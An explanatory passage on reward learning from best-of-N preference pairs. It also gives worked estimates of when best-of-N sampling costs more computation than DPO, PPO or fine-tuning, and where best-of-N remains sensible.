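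Developers who sample many responses to a prompt also have to choose which two to pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study two common methods that both use the best of N responses as the preferred one. Best-against-random pairs it with one of the others at random, and best-against-worst pairs it with the lowest-ranked response.

A larger N has two opposite effects on a reward model trained on such pairs. It widens the gaps between the scores the model should learn, which makes their order easier to learn from few examples. But it also concentrates the comparisons on the very best responses, so the model gets few comparisons between middling ones. The three-response example shows both effects. To keep the gaps finite, the table uses a simplified version from their theory, which draws the rejected response separately from the reference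 model. It leaves out pairs of identical responses.

| N | Learned lead of B over A | Learned lead of C over B | Share of pairs that compare A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 39% |
| 4 | 2.23 | 0.94 | 26% |
| 16 | 8.03 | 3.95 | 2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should generate many responses per prompt (a large N) when labels are scarce, and few when generation is the main constraint. They tested this on UltraFeedback prompts with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an existing reward model as the true reward. With few preference pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy, and pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one. With many pairs, these differences mostly disappeared. Using 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as using 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the N = 2 setting needed half as many generated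 responses. On artificial data with many pairs, the smaller N gave better results, by up to 10 percentage points.

The advice for scarce labels depends on what counts as one label. A tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues give the number of comparisons as about $\log_2N$, which is actually the number of rounds. If people can only compare two responses at a time, the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A large N reduces labelling work only when people can quickly pick the best of many responses, as they may be able to with images.

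They also find the responses should be spread across the quality range that matters for the task. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose with more low-scoring responses and fell with more high-scoring ones, probably because the important distinction there is between harmful and acceptable answers.

All these results concern the accuracy of the reward model, not the quality of a language model trained with it. DPO's poorer results with best-against-worst pairs in *Finding the Sweet Spot* suggest that the two can differ.

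### When best-of-N costs more than DPO

Computation is easier to compare than data. Suppose the language model and the reward model each have $P$ parameters, and developers have 60,000 pairs of 300-token responses, or 36 million tokens. Assume that a model needs $2P$ operations to read or generate a token and $6P$ to train on one, that training makes a single pass through the pairs, and that prompt tokens need no computation.

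| Method | Operations before the first query | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | $1.1\times10^8P$ | $600P$ |
| Unlikelihood training | $2.2\times10^8P$ | $600P$ |
| DPO | $2.9\times10^8P$ | $600P$ |
| PPO | $2.2\times10^8P$, plus about $5{,}400P$ per sampled response | $600P$ |
| Best-of-16 | $2.2\times10^8P$ | $19{,}200P$ |

DPO takes more computation than unlikelihood training because the frozen reference model also has to process both responses. The figure for PPO includes generating each response, running the reward and reference models on it, and updating the language model and a value network of the same size once each. With 60,000 sampled responses, these steps add about $3.2\times10^8P$.

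Best-of-16 generates and scores 4,800 tokens per query, which takes $18{,}600P$ more operations than generating a single response. Training its reward model takes $7.2\times10^7P$ fewer operations than DPO, so best-of-16 uses more total computation than DPO only after about 3,900 queries. It uses more than preferred-only fine-tuning or unlikelihood training from the first query, because training the reward model takes at least as many operations as either method.

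The break-even point with DPO moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Queries before best-of-N costs more than DPO |
|---|---|
| None (best-of-16) | 3,900 |
| N = 4 | 17,000 |
| N = 128 | 470 |
| A suitable reward model already exists | 15,500 |
| The reward model is a tenth of the size | 27,000 |
| A program checks the answers, so there is no reward model | 32,000 |
| Developers run DPO five times to find good settings | 66,000 |

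For a public service, even 66,000 queries is very few. Counting operations may also make best-of-N look more efficient than it is, since hardware usually runs less efficiently when generating text one token at a time than when training. But a system can generate the N responses in parallel, so users need not wait N times as long. The comparison also assumes that the two methods give equally good answers. In the Anthropic dialogue test, this was roughly true only once best-of-N's performance had levelled off at N = 128, where the break-even point is 470 queries.

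### Where best-of-N is still sensible

Best-of-N makes sense when there are only a few queries to answer, as in the AlpacaFarm evaluation, whose 805 instructions are well below the break-even point for best-of-16. It also suits generating training data, since the number of prompts is limited. Sampling and scoring 16 responses to a prompt and then fine-tuning on the best one takes about $21{,}000P$, while serving a query with best-of-16 adds $18{,}600P$ each time. Distilling best-of-16 into the model therefore saves computation once the number of queries exceeds the number of training prompts by about 13%, although AlpacaFarm's results suggest that distillation loses some of the quality.

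Using a reward model to choose among a model's responses may be the only option when developers can't change the model's weights, for instance because they reach it through a company's paid service. They need only the text of the responses, and can train a small reward model of their own.

Best-of-N also takes little computation to test a reward model before PPO. Developers could draw 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and score them, using about 7% of the computation that went into training the reward model. Subsets of the same 64 samples give the results for every smaller N. If people like the selected responses less as N grows, PPO would probably over-optimise the same reward model. A good result is less conclusive, because PPO can produce overrated responses that 64 samples would almost never include.
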